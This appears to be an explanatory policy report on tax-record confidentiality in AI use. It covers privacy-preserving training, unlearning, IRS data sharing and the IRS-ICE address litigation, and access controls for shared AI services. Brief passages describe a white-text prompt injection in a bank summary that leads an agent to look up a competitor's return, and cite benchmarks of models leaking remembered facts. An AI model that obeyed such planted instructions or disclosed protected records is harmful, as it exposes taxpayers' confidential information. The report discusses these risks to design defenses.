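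The formal guarantee at ε = 8 is therefore weak, but real attacks often recover much less than the formula allows. Noor and colleagues recovered nothing in 9,600 extraction attempts on models trained with ε = 5, or in a smaller set of tests at ε = 8. The training method limits how far each example can move the weights and then adds random noise. With the limit but no noise, attacks on the Llama model recovered every item it had been trained on 50 times.

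The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model trained with ε of at most 2 and with no detected memorization. Its guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not one person. For a taxpayer whose returns filled ten sequences, ε would grow to 20 and the factor to about 485 million. A tax agency would therefore have to group each taxpayer's records before training. Even then, the landscaper's sister would have weaker protection than the formula gives, because she appears in two taxpayers' files.

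Differential privacy also reduces accuracy. VaultGemma correctly answered 11 percent of the questions in a trivia test, compared with 40 percent for a similar Google model trained without differential privacy. Sinha and colleagues judged it about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. In the study by Noor and colleagues, the Llama model's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 79 to 47 percent at ε = 5. Guessing would score about 33 percent.

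*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) measured factual errors in a model that was fine-tuned on recent Wikipedia articles and then wrote about the same topics. For articles about AI, 32.9 percent of the model's claims were correct before fine-tuning, 37.7 percent after ordinary fine-tuning, and 31.6 percent after differentially private fine-tuning at ε = 8. The private version had therefore apparently learned nothing useful about these topics. It tended to invent facts rather than omit them, which would be a serious fault in an audit memo.

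These were small models, and larger training sets should reduce the loss. Differential privacy in training also does not protect a tax return included in a prompt, because the model reads it in full.

### Removing a record after training

If a vendor admitted that it had trained a model on tax records, the surest remedy would be to retrain the model without them, which is extremely expensive for a frontier model. Machine unlearning is an attempt to adjust the finished weights instead, so that the model behaves as if it had never been trained on the records.

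Wei and colleagues tried three unlearning methods on their largest model. None reduced the model's knowledge of the target passages to that of a model that had never seen them while leaving the rest intact, and all three damaged its memory of similar passages it was supposed to keep. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) compared eleven methods on how well they forgot the target data, kept other abilities, resisted membership tests and gave the user evidence of deletion. None did well on all four, although an addition the paper proposes came close.

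A vendor could also fake unlearning. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) did this by changing only a model's outputs and leaving its internal representation of the data intact. One of their methods used a filter that recognised the supposedly deleted records. Checks of outputs alone passed the fakes about 97 percent of the time. A check that compared the model's internal activity before and after unlearning rejected more than 99 percent of them. The tests used image classifiers, however, and an auditor could run the internal check only if the vendor ran the model from before and after unlearning under observation. If the IRS can only send prompts to a hosted model, it has no reliable way to confirm that the vendor has removed a tax return.

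### A model tuned for the agency's own use

Training on tax records can also be lawful. The IRS might want a model trained on thousands of its past audits, and the contractor exception could let a vendor tune one for tax administration.

If the original model is closed, its developer or a cloud provider usually has to tune it and hold the result. Tuning often produces an adapter, a small file of extra weights that works only with the original model. The contract should reserve the adapter for the IRS, require its deletion, and specify who may copy it. If the model is downloadable, the IRS can tune it on its own servers and keep all the weights there.

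The tax code doesn't specify whether such weights are return information. They arguably are, because the definition covers data that the IRS prepares in connection with returns. The IRS could argue that weights resemble the statistical composites that the law excludes, but that argument fails if someone can extract a taxpayer's details from the weights.

Copyright law has a similar dispute over whether a model contains copies of its training data. According to Ahmed and colleagues, a German court ruled in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that memorized text inside a model can be an infringing copy. That decision was under appeal in January 2026. Sinha and colleagues write that a model doesn't "contain" its training data as a copy, though it can sometimes generate that data. For tax records, the model's ability to generate the data matters more, because the law protects the information in any form. The safest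 course is to treat the weights as return information unless strong evidence shows that nobody can recover a taxpayer's details from them.

In its 2024 privacy memo, the IRS told staff to have safeguards that "purge data or otherwise prevent re-disclosure" after an authorised AI use. Since an agency can't reliably purge one return from a model's weights, it would have to control who can query the model. A database can check whether an examiner may open a particular file, but weights have no such check, so an examiner with permission to see only the landscaper's return might get the tuned model to reveal a neighbour's.

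The IRS could limit the model to staff who are allowed to see every file in the training set, but that would exclude most examiners. A better design would use invented audits to teach the model how to write a memo, and retrieve the facts of each real case from a database that checks the user's permissions.

If the IRS does tune on real files, it can run tests that no outsider could, because it controls the training. It can remove duplicates, plant markers and train comparison models without particular records. It should also attempt extraction, because Noor and colleagues found that statistical privacy scores poorly predicted which details would come out. If a test recovers a real taxpayer's number, the IRS can discard the adapter and tune a new one without that file, at a tiny fraction of the cost of retraining a frontier model.

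## How tax records pass from one agency to another

Other government agencies, as well as an AI vendor, may receive the landscaper's file. Suppose three requests follow the audit. The state tax agency wants to know whether the owner also underpaid state tax. A county benefits office wants to check the income of the owner's sister, who has applied for food assistance. A federal investigator suspects that the owner lied on an application for a government-backed loan. Section 6103 requires a separate legal basis for each request, even though all three come from government.

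### The steps of a lawful transfer

Even when another agency has a good reason to want a tax record, the IRS can share it only if the taxpayer consents or the request fits an exception in the Internal Revenue Code.

The exception also determines who may ask and for what purpose. Some exceptions specify the rank of the official who must sign the request. An agency that qualifies for one purpose doesn't automatically qualify for others, so the county office could use the record of the sister's interest income to decide her benefits but couldn't pass that record to the sheriff.

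The two agencies then normally put the terms in writing. These documents range from a memorandum of understanding to a technical description of how two computer systems connect, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Cannot Readily Identify All Federal Tax Information Data-Sharing Agreements* (2026). An agreement can set procedures and add limits, but it can't authorise a disclosure that the statute forbids.

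Next, the IRS should cut the record down to the fields the recipient needs. In a study that Tax Notes reproduces, the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation argued that giving data to a recipient that cannot use it is inconsistent with protecting confidentiality. Their example was child support collection, for which tax data is often too old.

The IRS sends the data over an encrypted connection and logs the date, the purpose and the recipient. The receiving agency must restrict access, keep its own records of requests and follow Publication 1075. The IRS Office of Safeguards normally reviews the agency every three years. If the office finds security problems, the agency must file a plan twice a year with a completion date for each repair. The tax code lets the IRS refuse to send more data to an agency that doesn't meet the standards. When the agency has finished with the records,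 it must return or destroy them.

### Routes for state taxes, benefits and crime

The table shows the exceptions that the three requesters could use. Federal investigators have two, depending on whether they have a court order.

| Requester | Part of section 6103 | What it can obtain | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| State tax agency | (d) | Returns and return information needed to administer state taxes | Written request from the agency's head, naming the staff who will receive the data |
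| Benefits agency | (l)(7) | Income data, such as the interest and dividends that banks report | Only to decide who qualifies for certain benefits and how much they should receive |
| Federal investigators with a court order | (i)(1) | Returns and the rest of the file | A judge finds reasonable cause to believe that someone committed a specific crime, and investigators can't reasonably get the data elsewhere |
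| Federal investigators without a court order | (i)(2) | Information that did not come from the taxpayer, plus the taxpayer's name, address and identifying number | Written request from the agency's head, with details of the taxpayer and the case |

Most agreements to share tax records serve state and local tax administration. States often base their own income tax on federal figures, so if the IRS adds $19,000 to a landscaper's income, the state will probably want to add it too. The governor can't be named to receive the records.

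Benefits agencies have a narrower exception. The county office could learn that the sister earned $900 in bank interest, but it couldn't see her medical deductions. Other parts of section 6103 cover Social Security, student aid and health insurance subsidies, each with its own limits on what the recipient may obtain.

For non-tax crimes, how an investigator can get tax information depends on who supplied it. The owner supplied the $412,000 receipts figure on the return, so the loan investigator would need a court order to get it. A written request could be enough for a bank's annual report of the interest it paid, because the bank supplied it. The same bank summary could require a court order or only a written request, depending on whether the owner or the bank handed it over. The AI-written audit memo mixes both types of information, so the IRS would have to separate them before releasing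 any of it on a written request.

### The Privacy Act and computer matching

The Privacy Act of 1974 also applies to these transfers. It covers records about citizens and permanent residents that federal agencies look up by name or another identifier, and it bars agencies from disclosing them without written consent unless an exception applies. Under the "routine use" exception, an agency that has published a notice may share records for a purpose compatible with the one it collected them for. This is a loose form of purpose limitation, the rule against using data for purposes unrelated to the one it was collected for. The exception doesn't permit tax disclosures that section 6103 forbids.

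Congress added rules on computer matching in 1988, when agencies were increasingly comparing whole files instead of looking up one person at a time. The main type of matching program is a computerised comparison of records from two federal systems, or of federal records with state or local ones. Its purpose may be to check who qualifies for a federal benefit program, check whether recipients are following the rules, or recover debts and overpayments under such a program. Certain comparisons of federal payroll and personnel records also count as matching programs.

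Before the comparison starts, the agencies must sign a matching agreement. It gives the purpose and legal authority, lists each data element, and estimates the number of records and any savings. It also sets out how the agencies will notify people, check the results, secure the files and destroy them afterwards, and it restricts copying and further disclosure. An agreement lasts at most 18 months and can be extended by one year.

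A Data Integrity Board at each federal agency involved must approve the agreement. The board consists of senior officials, including the agency's privacy official and its inspector general if it has one. It normally needs an analysis showing that the match is likely to be worth its cost. The agencies also send the agreement to Congress and publish a notice at least 30 days before starting.

The rules give people the most protection after a match. Suppose the comparison shows that the sister earned $2,400 in interest, enough to reduce her benefits. She may have closed the account last year or held it jointly with somebody else, so before cutting her benefits the county must generally verify the information independently, tell her what it found and give her a chance to contest it. The county must wait 30 days unless the benefit program sets its own waiting period.

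These rules do not cover several kinds of tax matches, including comparisons of data that the IRS gives to state tax agencies, comparisons for tax administration, and programs that take money from refunds to pay debts such as overdue child support. The IRS therefore would not need a matching agreement to compare every landscaper's return with reports from banks. Section 6103 and the ordinary rules for audits and appeals would still apply.

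### The dispute over "information silos"

Supporters of wider sharing point to improper payments, which federal agencies estimated at about $162 billion for the 2024 fiscal year, according to GAO. Most of that was overpayments. A person can hide income from a benefits office that relies on the applicant's word, or claim the same benefit in two states that don't compare their records. Sharing can also help honest applicants. Students who apply for federal aid can let the IRS send their income details directly instead of copying figures from an old return.

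In March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*. It instructed agency heads to give designated federal officials access to unclassified records and to remove internal rules that blocked sharing between agencies. The instructions applied only as far as the law allowed, so the order created no new exception to section 6103. But agencies now expected staff who refused a request to have a legal reason rather than rely on custom.

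Opponents worry that sharing copies one agency's mistakes into other agencies' decisions. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration found in June 2025 that the IRS had sent incorrect tax data to the Department of Education, which could have led to miscalculated student aid or delayed offers. An affected student would have to persuade one agency to correct a figure that came from another.

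Wider sharing can also break a promise that people relied on when they filed. In 2017 the IRS told the *Washington Post* that it was not authorised to share tax data with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. Many immigrants without a Social Security number file returns using a special taxpayer number. In a lawsuit against the IRS, the community group Somos Un Pueblo Unido said that some of its members had filed this way while under deportation orders. If the government can use old returns for a new purpose, people like them have a reason to stop filing.

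### How many agreements the IRS has

TIGTA's June 2026 report identified 1,124 agreements under which the IRS shares federal tax information with outside organisations. The number of organisations is smaller because one agency can have several agreements. Ohio had 42, the most of any state, while Nevada, which has no state income tax, had four. The oldest agreement, with Guam, dates from 1977.

TIGTA had planned only to describe these agreements to the public, but it found that the IRS had no complete list of them. The privacy office's library held 1,094. The other 30 came from individual IRS units, which had made them without involving the privacy office, although IRS rules require units to involve it in agreements with government agencies. There may be more, because TIGTA relied on the units that answered its request.

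The procurement office had a larger gap in its records. Its system didn't record which contracts give tax data to private organisations, so the office couldn't list them. The information technology office separately identified 27, including some for scanning tax documents at contractors' premises. An AI vendor that received returns under the contractor exception might therefore not appear in any central list, although the cybersecurity staff who assess contractors would probably know about it.

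The volume of sharing is also hard to establish. According to TIGTA, the IRS reported more than 35 billion disclosures of taxpayer information to other agencies in 2024, or roughly 100 for every US resident. A footnote gives the 2025 figure as 18.2 million. TIGTA doesn't explain the drop of more than 99.9 percent, and a misprint or a change in counting seems more likely than a real drop of that size.

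The IRS agreed to create a central database but could not say when, because of staffing changes. In its formal reply, which is less definite, the IRS described two existing systems, one for agreements and one for contracts, and promised that the two offices would cooperate "as needed". Until someone combines the two systems' lists, the IRS can't readily tell the landscaper which organisations are entitled to receive parts of the return, or be sure that it has reviewed each of them.

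### The agreement with Immigration and Customs Enforcement

On 7 April 2025, the Treasury Secretary and the Secretary of Homeland Security signed an agreement to give taxpayers' home addresses to ICE. *A watchdog report flags security risks in the IRS-ICE taxpayer data-sharing deal* (Hussein, 2026) reports that the acting IRS commissioner resigned over the deal.

The agreement relied on section 6103(i)(2), which allows some disclosures for criminal investigations without a court order. The suspected crime was usually failing to leave the country after a final deportation order. Taxpayers normally supply their own addresses, and disclosing information they supply ordinarily requires a court order, but an exception covers names, addresses and taxpayer numbers.

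The IRS had long read the exception more narrowly. Its 2025 manual still said that "Requests for addresses only are invalid" (Edwards, 2026, *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*). On that reading, investigators could get an address along with other information from the file but couldn't use the exception just to find someone.

The agreement set substantial limits. For each person, ICE had to supply a name and address, the tax years concerned, the date and case number of the deportation order, and why the information might be relevant. It also had to identify the officers "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation, a phrase from the statute. The IRS promised to check each request and return any that were incomplete.

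These checks would take time if officials made them one by one. In July 2025, *The IRS Is Building a Vast System* (Asher-Schapiro, 2025) reported that the news organisation ProPublica had obtained the blueprint for a program to let ICE get addresses "on demand". An IRS engineer who had reviewed the blueprint warned that the program would probably supply wrong addresses and lead ICE to target the wrong people.

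Asher-Schapiro reports that Andrew De Mello, the acting chief lawyer at the IRS, had already refused an ICE request for 7.3 million addresses. De Mello cited several legal "deficiencies", including the lack of written assurance that each person was under criminal investigation. He was out of the job two days later, on 27 June. People familiar with the dispute said officials had forced him out, and the administration did not answer ProPublica's questions about it.

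On the same day, ICE sent the IRS a request covering about 1.28 million people. The IRS replied in August with 47,289 records. TIGTA calculated in *The IRS Provided Addresses for Nearly 47,000 Persons* (2026) that these belonged to about 46,965 individuals. The IRS said it shared no tax information other than addresses.

### How the program matched people

The IRS program was ordinary rule-based software. If ICE supplied a Social Security number or other taxpayer number, the program compared the number and name with IRS records. It checked ICE's address field only for a five-digit or nine-digit number, which it treated as a postal code. Without a taxpayer number, the program required an exact match on both name and address.

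As a result, the program accepted some requests with no usable address. TIGTA found that the IRS had released addresses when the address ICE supplied amounted to "failed to provide" followed by an invented postal code such as 99999. A five-digit house number could also pass as a postal code. After TIGTA raised the problem, the IRS estimated that less than 5 percent of the records, at most about 2,360, had potentially incomplete or insufficient addresses.

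The same program also rejected good matches over trivial differences, treating "AVE" and "AVE." as different streets and "John Michael" and "Johnmichael" as different names. TIGTA looked for examples but didn't count either type of error, so nobody knows how many of ICE's requests the program wrongly rejected. It also didn't trace ICE's records to their source, so its findings don't show how many of the people really were under criminal investigation.

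A better program, with or without AI, could have recognised that "AVENUE" and "AVE" mean the same thing, and would then have sent ICE more addresses. That would have made the legal problem larger unless the program also checked whether each request was lawful.

### Why courts reached different results

Three lawsuits over the arrangement have produced what look like contradictory rulings.

| Case | What the plaintiffs challenged | Latest ruling | Effect |
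|---|---|---|---|
| *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent* | The agreement as written | The federal appeals court in Washington refused to block it, 24 February 2026 | The agreement remains in place |
| *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. IRS* | The procedure the IRS used | The same appeals court upheld an injunction, 8 September 2026 | The IRS may share addresses with ICE only in strict compliance with the statute |
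| *Community Economic Development Center v. Bessent* | The sharing and use of the data by several agencies | A federal judge in Massachusetts blocked ICE's use of the data, 5 February 2026 | ICE may not view, use or pass on what it received |

In the *Centro* case, the plaintiffs argued that the exception doesn't cover requests for an address alone. They pointed out that Congress had written a separate provision for locating fugitives, which requires a court order. Edwards, writing for all three judges, rejected this reading because the text plainly allows the IRS to disclose addresses. The old IRS manual could not change what the statute means. But the court stressed that it was judging only the agreement, not anything the agencies had done since signing it.

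In the *Center for Taxpayer Rights* case, the government told Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly that one ICE employee had received all of the roughly 47,000 IRS responses. It argued that an officer could be personally and directly engaged in an investigation that begins with a high-level view of agency data. She disagreed, holding that "personally" and "directly" exclude someone who merely passes information on. In November 2025 she ordered the IRS to stop sharing except in strict compliance with the statute.

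The government's interpretation is hard to accept because there were so many records. If the employee had spent just ten minutes on each one, the work would have taken almost four years full-time.

In February 2026 the IRS told the courts about the faulty addresses. On 26 February, Kollar-Kotelly found that the agency had broken the law "approximately 42,695 times", as Fortune's *The IRS turned over confidential taxpayer info to ICE approximately 42,695 times* (2026) reported. Her count is far higher than the agency's estimate of less than 5 percent because the IRS estimated only how many requests contained a visibly bad address. She counted every match made by taxpayer number, because the IRS had not confirmed for any of them that ICE supplied the taxpayer's address. According to FedScoop, the program had matched only the other 4,594 records by address.

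Her finding was part of an order about whether to add new evidence during the appeal, not a final judgment, but in September the appeals court largely agreed with her. The court said the procedure probably broke the law in at least two ways, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026). First, it didn't require ICE to supply the taxpayer's address. In a passage quoted by Law & Crime, the judges noted that "any random five or nine digits" in the address field would do. Second, it didn't limit disclosure to people directly engaged in the investigation.

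The two appeals rulings are therefore compatible. ICE may ask for addresses alone, but the IRS must check that each request meets the statute's conditions. News reports sometimes blurred this distinction. Reuters's *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (Raymond, 2026) correctly described the September decision as upholding an injunction against an IRS policy, but readers could easily take the headline to mean that all such sharing is illegal.

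In early December 2026 both injunctions were still in force. At a hearing on the Massachusetts order on 7 October, another appeals court repeatedly suggested that the government's argument could give it access to almost anyone's tax records, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*. No ruling in that appeal had been reported. The IRS said that it had sent ICE no further data under the agreement, and that the department had confirmed it would not use the data it already held while the lawsuits continued.

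The IRS might still have to share such addresses in future. Under Section 6103(i)(2), the IRS "shall" disclose the information when it receives a valid request. If ICE supplied a real address for each person and named the officers working on each case, the IRS would find it hard to refuse on the grounds the courts have accepted so far.

### Which step failed

The legal exception existed, the written agreement repeated its conditions, and the IRS sent only one field. The transfer went wrong in the IRS's checks of the request and the recipient. Its program tested whether the address field contained digits, but the statute required the taxpayer's address. The program also could not test whether the person receiving the data was investigating anyone.

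The address requirement makes investigators show that they already know something about the person, even when they are asking for an address, as ICE was. It also gives the IRS a second way to catch a mistyped number or a stolen identity. For example, if someone used another person's Social Security number at work, ICE could ask about the wrong taxpayer.

The safeguards step failed as well. The IRS had reviewed ICE's security in November 2023, because ICE was already receiving some tax data through the Department of Justice. TIGTA found that problems from that review remained open when the IRS sent the addresses in August 2025. Their nature and severity are blacked out in the public version of TIGTA's report. ICE had missed three deadlines in a row to submit a plan for fixing them, and the plan it filed in July 2025 gave no completion dates.

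In that plan, ICE said it had told its staff not to receive tax information directly, but to view it at federal prosecutors' offices or work with an IRS criminal investigator. TIGTA couldn't verify this, and a month later one ICE employee received more than 47,000 records, which is hard to reconcile with ICE's account. By May 2026, ICE had not sent its next update. The IRS had planned a new review for April, but a partial government shutdown postponed it.

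The IRS could have withheld the addresses until ICE corrected the problems. TIGTA made no recommendations, partly because the sharing had stopped and it was already conducting a wider review of safeguards. Bloomberg Government's *IRS Sharing Taxpayer Info With ICE Is a Data Governance Issue* (2026) argues that the scandal is the failure to put confidentiality first, not the sharing between agencies itself. The courts' reasoning mostly supports that view, because they objected to how the IRS carried out the agreement. The article gives less weight to the people who filed their returns when the IRS still said it would not share them for this purpose, an assurance that even a perfectly accurate program would have broken.

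The Privacy Act's matching rules would not have caught the errors. ICE compared more than a million records with tax files for criminal enforcement, not to check benefits, so the comparison didn't count as a matching program. The rules therefore didn't require a Data Integrity Board to approve the comparison, or require ICE to verify an address or notify anyone before acting on it. The Privacy Act probably didn't protect most of the people on the list anyway, because it covers only citizens and permanent residents. Their main protection was section 6103, which covers taxpayers whatever their immigration status.

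### The UK's statutory gateways

British law starts from a similar ban. Under section 18 of the Commissioners for Revenue and Customs Act 2005, officials of HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) may not disclose information they hold for its functions unless an exception applies. Other statutes create "gateways" for particular recipients and purposes. The Digital Economy Act 2017, for example, lets HMRC share data with specified public bodies to improve certain services, recover public debts and combat fraud. These gateways generally permit sharing but don't require it, so HMRC can refuse a request that seems excessive. Data protection law still requires any sharing to be necessary and proportionate. A gateway can also be wider than its American counterpart. Section 40 of the UK Borders Act 2007 lets HMRC give the Home Office information for administering immigration control without a criminal investigation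 of each person. British officials would therefore be freer than American ones to refuse a request to locate 1.28 million people, but they would also have a broader legal basis for granting it.

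## How a shared AI service can join records the law keeps apart

American and British rules are written for cases where one agency requests records, another checks the request, and someone sends a file. When several agencies use the same hosted AI service, facts from two of them can be combined without that transfer, and possibly without anyone making the check.

The software around a shared AI model can join records that the law keeps apart. This software searches documents, opens databases, keeps notes between tasks and returns answers. Sharing the model doesn't join records by itself, because inference leaves the weights unchanged. The IRS and a benefits office can send prompts to the same model without learning anything about each other's cases.

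### A search index with loose permissions

A retrieval tool searches an index, which software builds by cutting each document into passages and converting each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The tool converts a user's question in the same way, finds the passages closest in meaning, and adds them to the prompt. Because this search compares only meanings, the builders have to store each document's permissions separately and make the software check them on every search.

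Suppose the IRS and a county benefits office shared one index, and nobody had copied the permissions into it. A caseworker who asked about the income of the landscaper's sister might get a paragraph from the audit memo about her $40,000 loan. That would be an unlawful disclosure, because the benefits exception covers income data such as bank interest, not audit files. The law is unsettled on whether the IRS would already have made a disclosure when it loaded its files into an index that caseworkers could search. The arguments are the same as those over whether sending a prompt to a vendor is a disclosure if nobody there reads it.

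One search is probably not a matching program under the Privacy Act, but a nightly search for all the county's applicants probably would be, since the Act's definition doesn't require anyone to copy a file. These rules wouldn't cover an index shared by two state agencies, because at least one of the record systems must be federal.

### An agent with broader access than its user

An agent opens a database through an account, and the database checks that account's rights. Developers often give the agent one account with broad rights so that it works for every user. An examiner entitled to see only one return can then get an answer that draws on many others. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with broad authority uses it on behalf of someone with less. A taxpayer could trigger it by hiding an instruction in a bank summary, such as a command in white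 text to look up a competitor's return.

If the agent and the examiner both work for the IRS, the record hasn't left the agency. The access may still be unlawful, because section 6103 lets Treasury employees see returns only when their tax duties require it.

When an agent working for one agency queries another agency's records, the question itself can disclose information. For example, if the agent asks a benefits database whether the sister of a taxpayer under audit receives food assistance, the question reveals the audit. The IRS's power to disclose limited facts during an investigation might cover that question, but it is unclear whether it would cover thousands of questions that an agent wrote itself.

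Checking many people's eligibility for benefits this way would very probably be a matching program. The federal hub for health insurance subsidies already queries the IRS about each applicant's income, under a matching agreement between the agencies. The same comparison is exempt when it is done for tax administration.

Bracken (2026) reported in November, in *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases*, that the IRS's Taxpayer Service Division was piloting an AI agent to help staff with "rote" tasks after the agency flags a possible fraud.

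### Memory carried from one task to the next

Some agents save notes so that they don't have to start each task from scratch. A note that the sister lent the owner $40,000 is useful throughout the landscaper's audit, but it shouldn't reappear when the same agent drafts a letter about her benefits. Old prompt logs can cause the same problem if developers feed them back to the agent as examples.

Showing the agent's note to benefits staff is a disclosure, but using it again in the same audit is neither a new disclosure nor a match. The matching rules don't fit an agent's memory well, because the agent consults its own notes instead of comparing two agencies' files. However, if staff retrieve notes by taxpayer's name, the collection could become a new system of records, for which the Privacy Act requires a published notice. It is unsettled whether an agent's own lookups by name would have the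 same effect.

*CIMemories* (2025), a test by researchers at Meta, measured how well models withhold remembered facts that are inappropriate for a task. Each invented user had more than 100 personal facts, and each task required some of them and made others inappropriate to share. The worst model revealed 69 percent of the facts it should have withheld. GPT-5 revealed 0.1 percent after one task but 9.6 percent after 40, because it revealed different facts in different tasks. Running the same prompts five times raised the figure to 25.1 percent.

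### Answers that reveal a record without showing it

An agent can disclose what is in a document without showing it. Suppose it will tell a caseworker only whether a person's income is above a given amount. By asking about the midpoint of the remaining range each time, the caseworker can find any income below about $1 million to the nearest dollar in 20 questions. Refusals can be just as revealing, because if the agent refuses to discuss a business only when it is under audit, anyone can find out which businesses are under audit by asking about them.

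Such answers are disclosures because they make return information known, even though nobody sees a document. It is harder to say how strong a hint must be to count as one. An agent that only puts the sister's application near the top of a list reveals something about her, but perhaps too little for a court to call it a disclosure.

### A fraud score built from three agencies' data

Suppose a benefits office buys an AI agent to look for fraud in food assistance. The agent reads tax, benefit and immigration records and returns only a score from 0 to 100, which is 87 for the sister.

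The score can reveal something about an applicant's tax records even if it includes no figure from them. Suppose tax records show undeclared income for 300 of 10,000 applicants. The agent gives a high score to 240 of those 300, and to 485 of the other 9,700. A caseworker who sees a high score then knows the chance of undeclared income is about 33 percent (240 out of 725), compared with 3 percent before seeing the score.

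If the IRS computes the score, it is probably return information, because the IRS prepared it from tax records. The objection that a food assistance score doesn't concern a return or a tax liability is weak when the score depends on income from a return. If the benefits office computes the score, the statute is less clear, since its definition centres on what the IRS receives or prepares. Publication 1075 is stricter and treats anything a recipient derives from federal tax information as federal tax information too. The office would have to follow that rule, though a court might read the statute more narrowly.

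The office would struggle to prove that the tax file made no difference to the sister's score, because a language model's explanation of its answer does not reliably show what influenced the answer. If the office ran the agent without access to the tax file, the restrictions on tax data would not apply to the score.

| Recipient | Could it lawfully receive the score? |
|---|---|
| IRS fraud examiner | Yes, for tax administration, if the laws on the benefit and immigration records also allow this use |
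| Benefits office | Only if the tax part comes from income data that its exception covers, and only to decide benefits |
| ICE | Not through the benefits exception; a score based on the sister's own return would ordinarily need a court order |
| Vendor hosting the agent | For IRS work, with a proper contract; for benefits work, generally not, because the contractor exception covers only tax administration |
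| The sister | Generally yes, unless the IRS decides that release would seriously impair tax administration |

The limit on vendors in benefits work could end the project before it starts.

Scoring all the applicants would also count as a matching program, so the office would have to verify the result before cutting the sister's benefits. A score alone can't be verified, so someone would first have to find out what fact it was based on. Hiding that fact protects her privacy at first but makes it harder for her to contest a mistake.

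### Why instructions to the model are not enough

The simplest safeguard is to tell the agent which records each user may see. *OrgAccess* (2025) tested this by giving models an organisation's permission rules and a series of employees' requests. On the hardest cases, which combined five permissions, GPT-4.1 scored 0.27 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. Newer models would probably do better. But Ko and colleagues measured a failure rate of about 7 percent for Claude 4.5 under a privacy instruction. At that rate, an agent working through 10,000 cases would still make about 700 forbidden links. Failure rates also vary between models, so an agency can't assume the next version will behave the same way.

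Ordinary software can enforce permissions more dependably by keeping the record away from the model. For example, each agency can have a separate tenant, an isolated part of the service with its own users, index, memory and logs. This prevents accidental mixing of records between agencies, but not between two examiners in the same tenant.

Another way is to leave the data where it is and have the agency that holds it answer narrow questions. The IRS could tell the county whether the sister's interest exceeded the program's limit without sending the amount. That answer is still a disclosure, so it needs a legal basis. The IRS would also have to fix the threshold or limit the number of questions. Otherwise, the county could work out the amount by asking about different thresholds.

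Access can also depend on the user and the purpose. When the examiner opens the landscaper's case, the agency's software could give the agent a temporary pass that names the examiner, the case and the purpose. Each database would check all three and release only what both the agent and the examiner may see. The pass would expire when the task ended. To stop an examiner from inventing a purpose, the software should look up the case in the agency's assignment records instead of relying on what the examiner types.

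A filter on the agent's output can catch a Social Security number or a figure copied from a tax return. It is much worse at catching a sentence such as "her income is well above the limit", and it can't determine whether a score of 87 reflects tax data. An official can catch some of these by reviewing each answer before it leaves the agency. But at five minutes each, 200 answers a day would take almost 17 hours, the work of two full-time staff. Reviewing only the answers that go to another agency is more realistic.

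### The IRS pilot that labels tax data

All of these checks work better if the software can identify which data is tax information. The IRS is testing a system for this, described in its privacy assessment *Enterprise Data Classification & Tagging* (2026), approved on 8 May. A catalogue program connects to IRS databases and checks a sample of the values in a column against a rule, such as whether they look like Social Security numbers or bank accounts. It then tags the data with its type and whether section 6103 protects it.

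The catalogue stores the tags, the rules and a confidence score for each match, but doesn't copy or change the tax records. Other software could use the tags to decide who may open a column, with refusal as the default. In May the pilot was still in a development environment, with a move to production planned after privacy and governance approval. The IRS answered "No" to the form's question about whether the project uses AI.

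The form also lists dozens of connections to other systems, including the main files on individuals' and businesses' accounts, which shows how much the catalogue could eventually cover. One connection is with the Department of Energy, with data going both ways. The IRS states elsewhere on the form that the system discloses no personal information to third parties outside the agency, so this connection may carry only other kinds of data.

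An audit memo may contain a protected figure in the middle of a sentence, where a column tag doesn't help. *Data Classification and Sensitivity Labeling Privacy Protections* (Hardman, 2026) set rules for documents on 29 May. IRS staff or software must label each sensitive document as Tax, Privacy or Controlled Unclassified Information, in descending order of sensitivity. If several labels apply, the document gets the most sensitive one. The label must stay with the data across databases and cloud systems, including while an application processes the data. The software must warn or stop anyone who tries to lower the label. A shared site labelled Privacy is not allowed to hold tax data.

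This suggests that an AI tool should give each answer the highest label of anything in the prompt. Under this rule, an agent that read one tax return and 50 public web pages would label its whole memo Tax. The rule is safe, but it would restrict many harmless answers, and staff might get used to justifying lower labels.

Neither set of labels records what a person may use the data for. The sister's bank interest and her medical deductions would both carry the Tax label, but the benefits office is allowed to receive only the interest. The pilot's finer tags could separate the two fields, but the software would still have to check who was asking and why.

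### USAi, the government-wide service

GSA also runs USAi, a shared AI service for federal agencies. It began in August 2025 as a free trial with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. More than 25 agencies were using it by June, and GSA planned to add 16 by the end of the year (Bordoloi, 2026, *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies*). GSA started charging for it in September. In October, Ryan Palmer, who leads its AI architecture, described a shift from small pilots to "operational use" (Bracken, 2026, *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?*).

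According to GSA's documents, agencies share models and infrastructure but not records. GSA set up dedicated environments for partner agencies and signed memorandums of understanding with them. Under GSA's *USAi Trial Privacy Policy*, each agency manages its own prompts and answers, and its administrator can see the logs for a limited time before the service deletes them. But Zach Whitman, then GSA's chief AI officer, said agencies "don't necessarily have complete autonomy" over which models they use, according to FedScoop's *GSA AI chief* (2025).

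An agency could still connect its databases to USAi through an application programming interface (API), which lets programs exchange data directly. In a June privacy assessment of its own environment, GSA (2026) requires a separate privacy review of any system that sends data to the API or receives exported conversations. One risk it lists is that a receiving system might use the data for unintended purposes. Finding out whether an agency had connected tax records to USAi would therefore require that agency's assessment, not GSA's.

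GSA deletes its own raw conversations after 30 days but keeps redacted ones for analysis and product improvement, and the assessment gives no time limit for those. GSA concluded that no Privacy Act notice applies, because staff don't regularly look up this information by a person's name or number.

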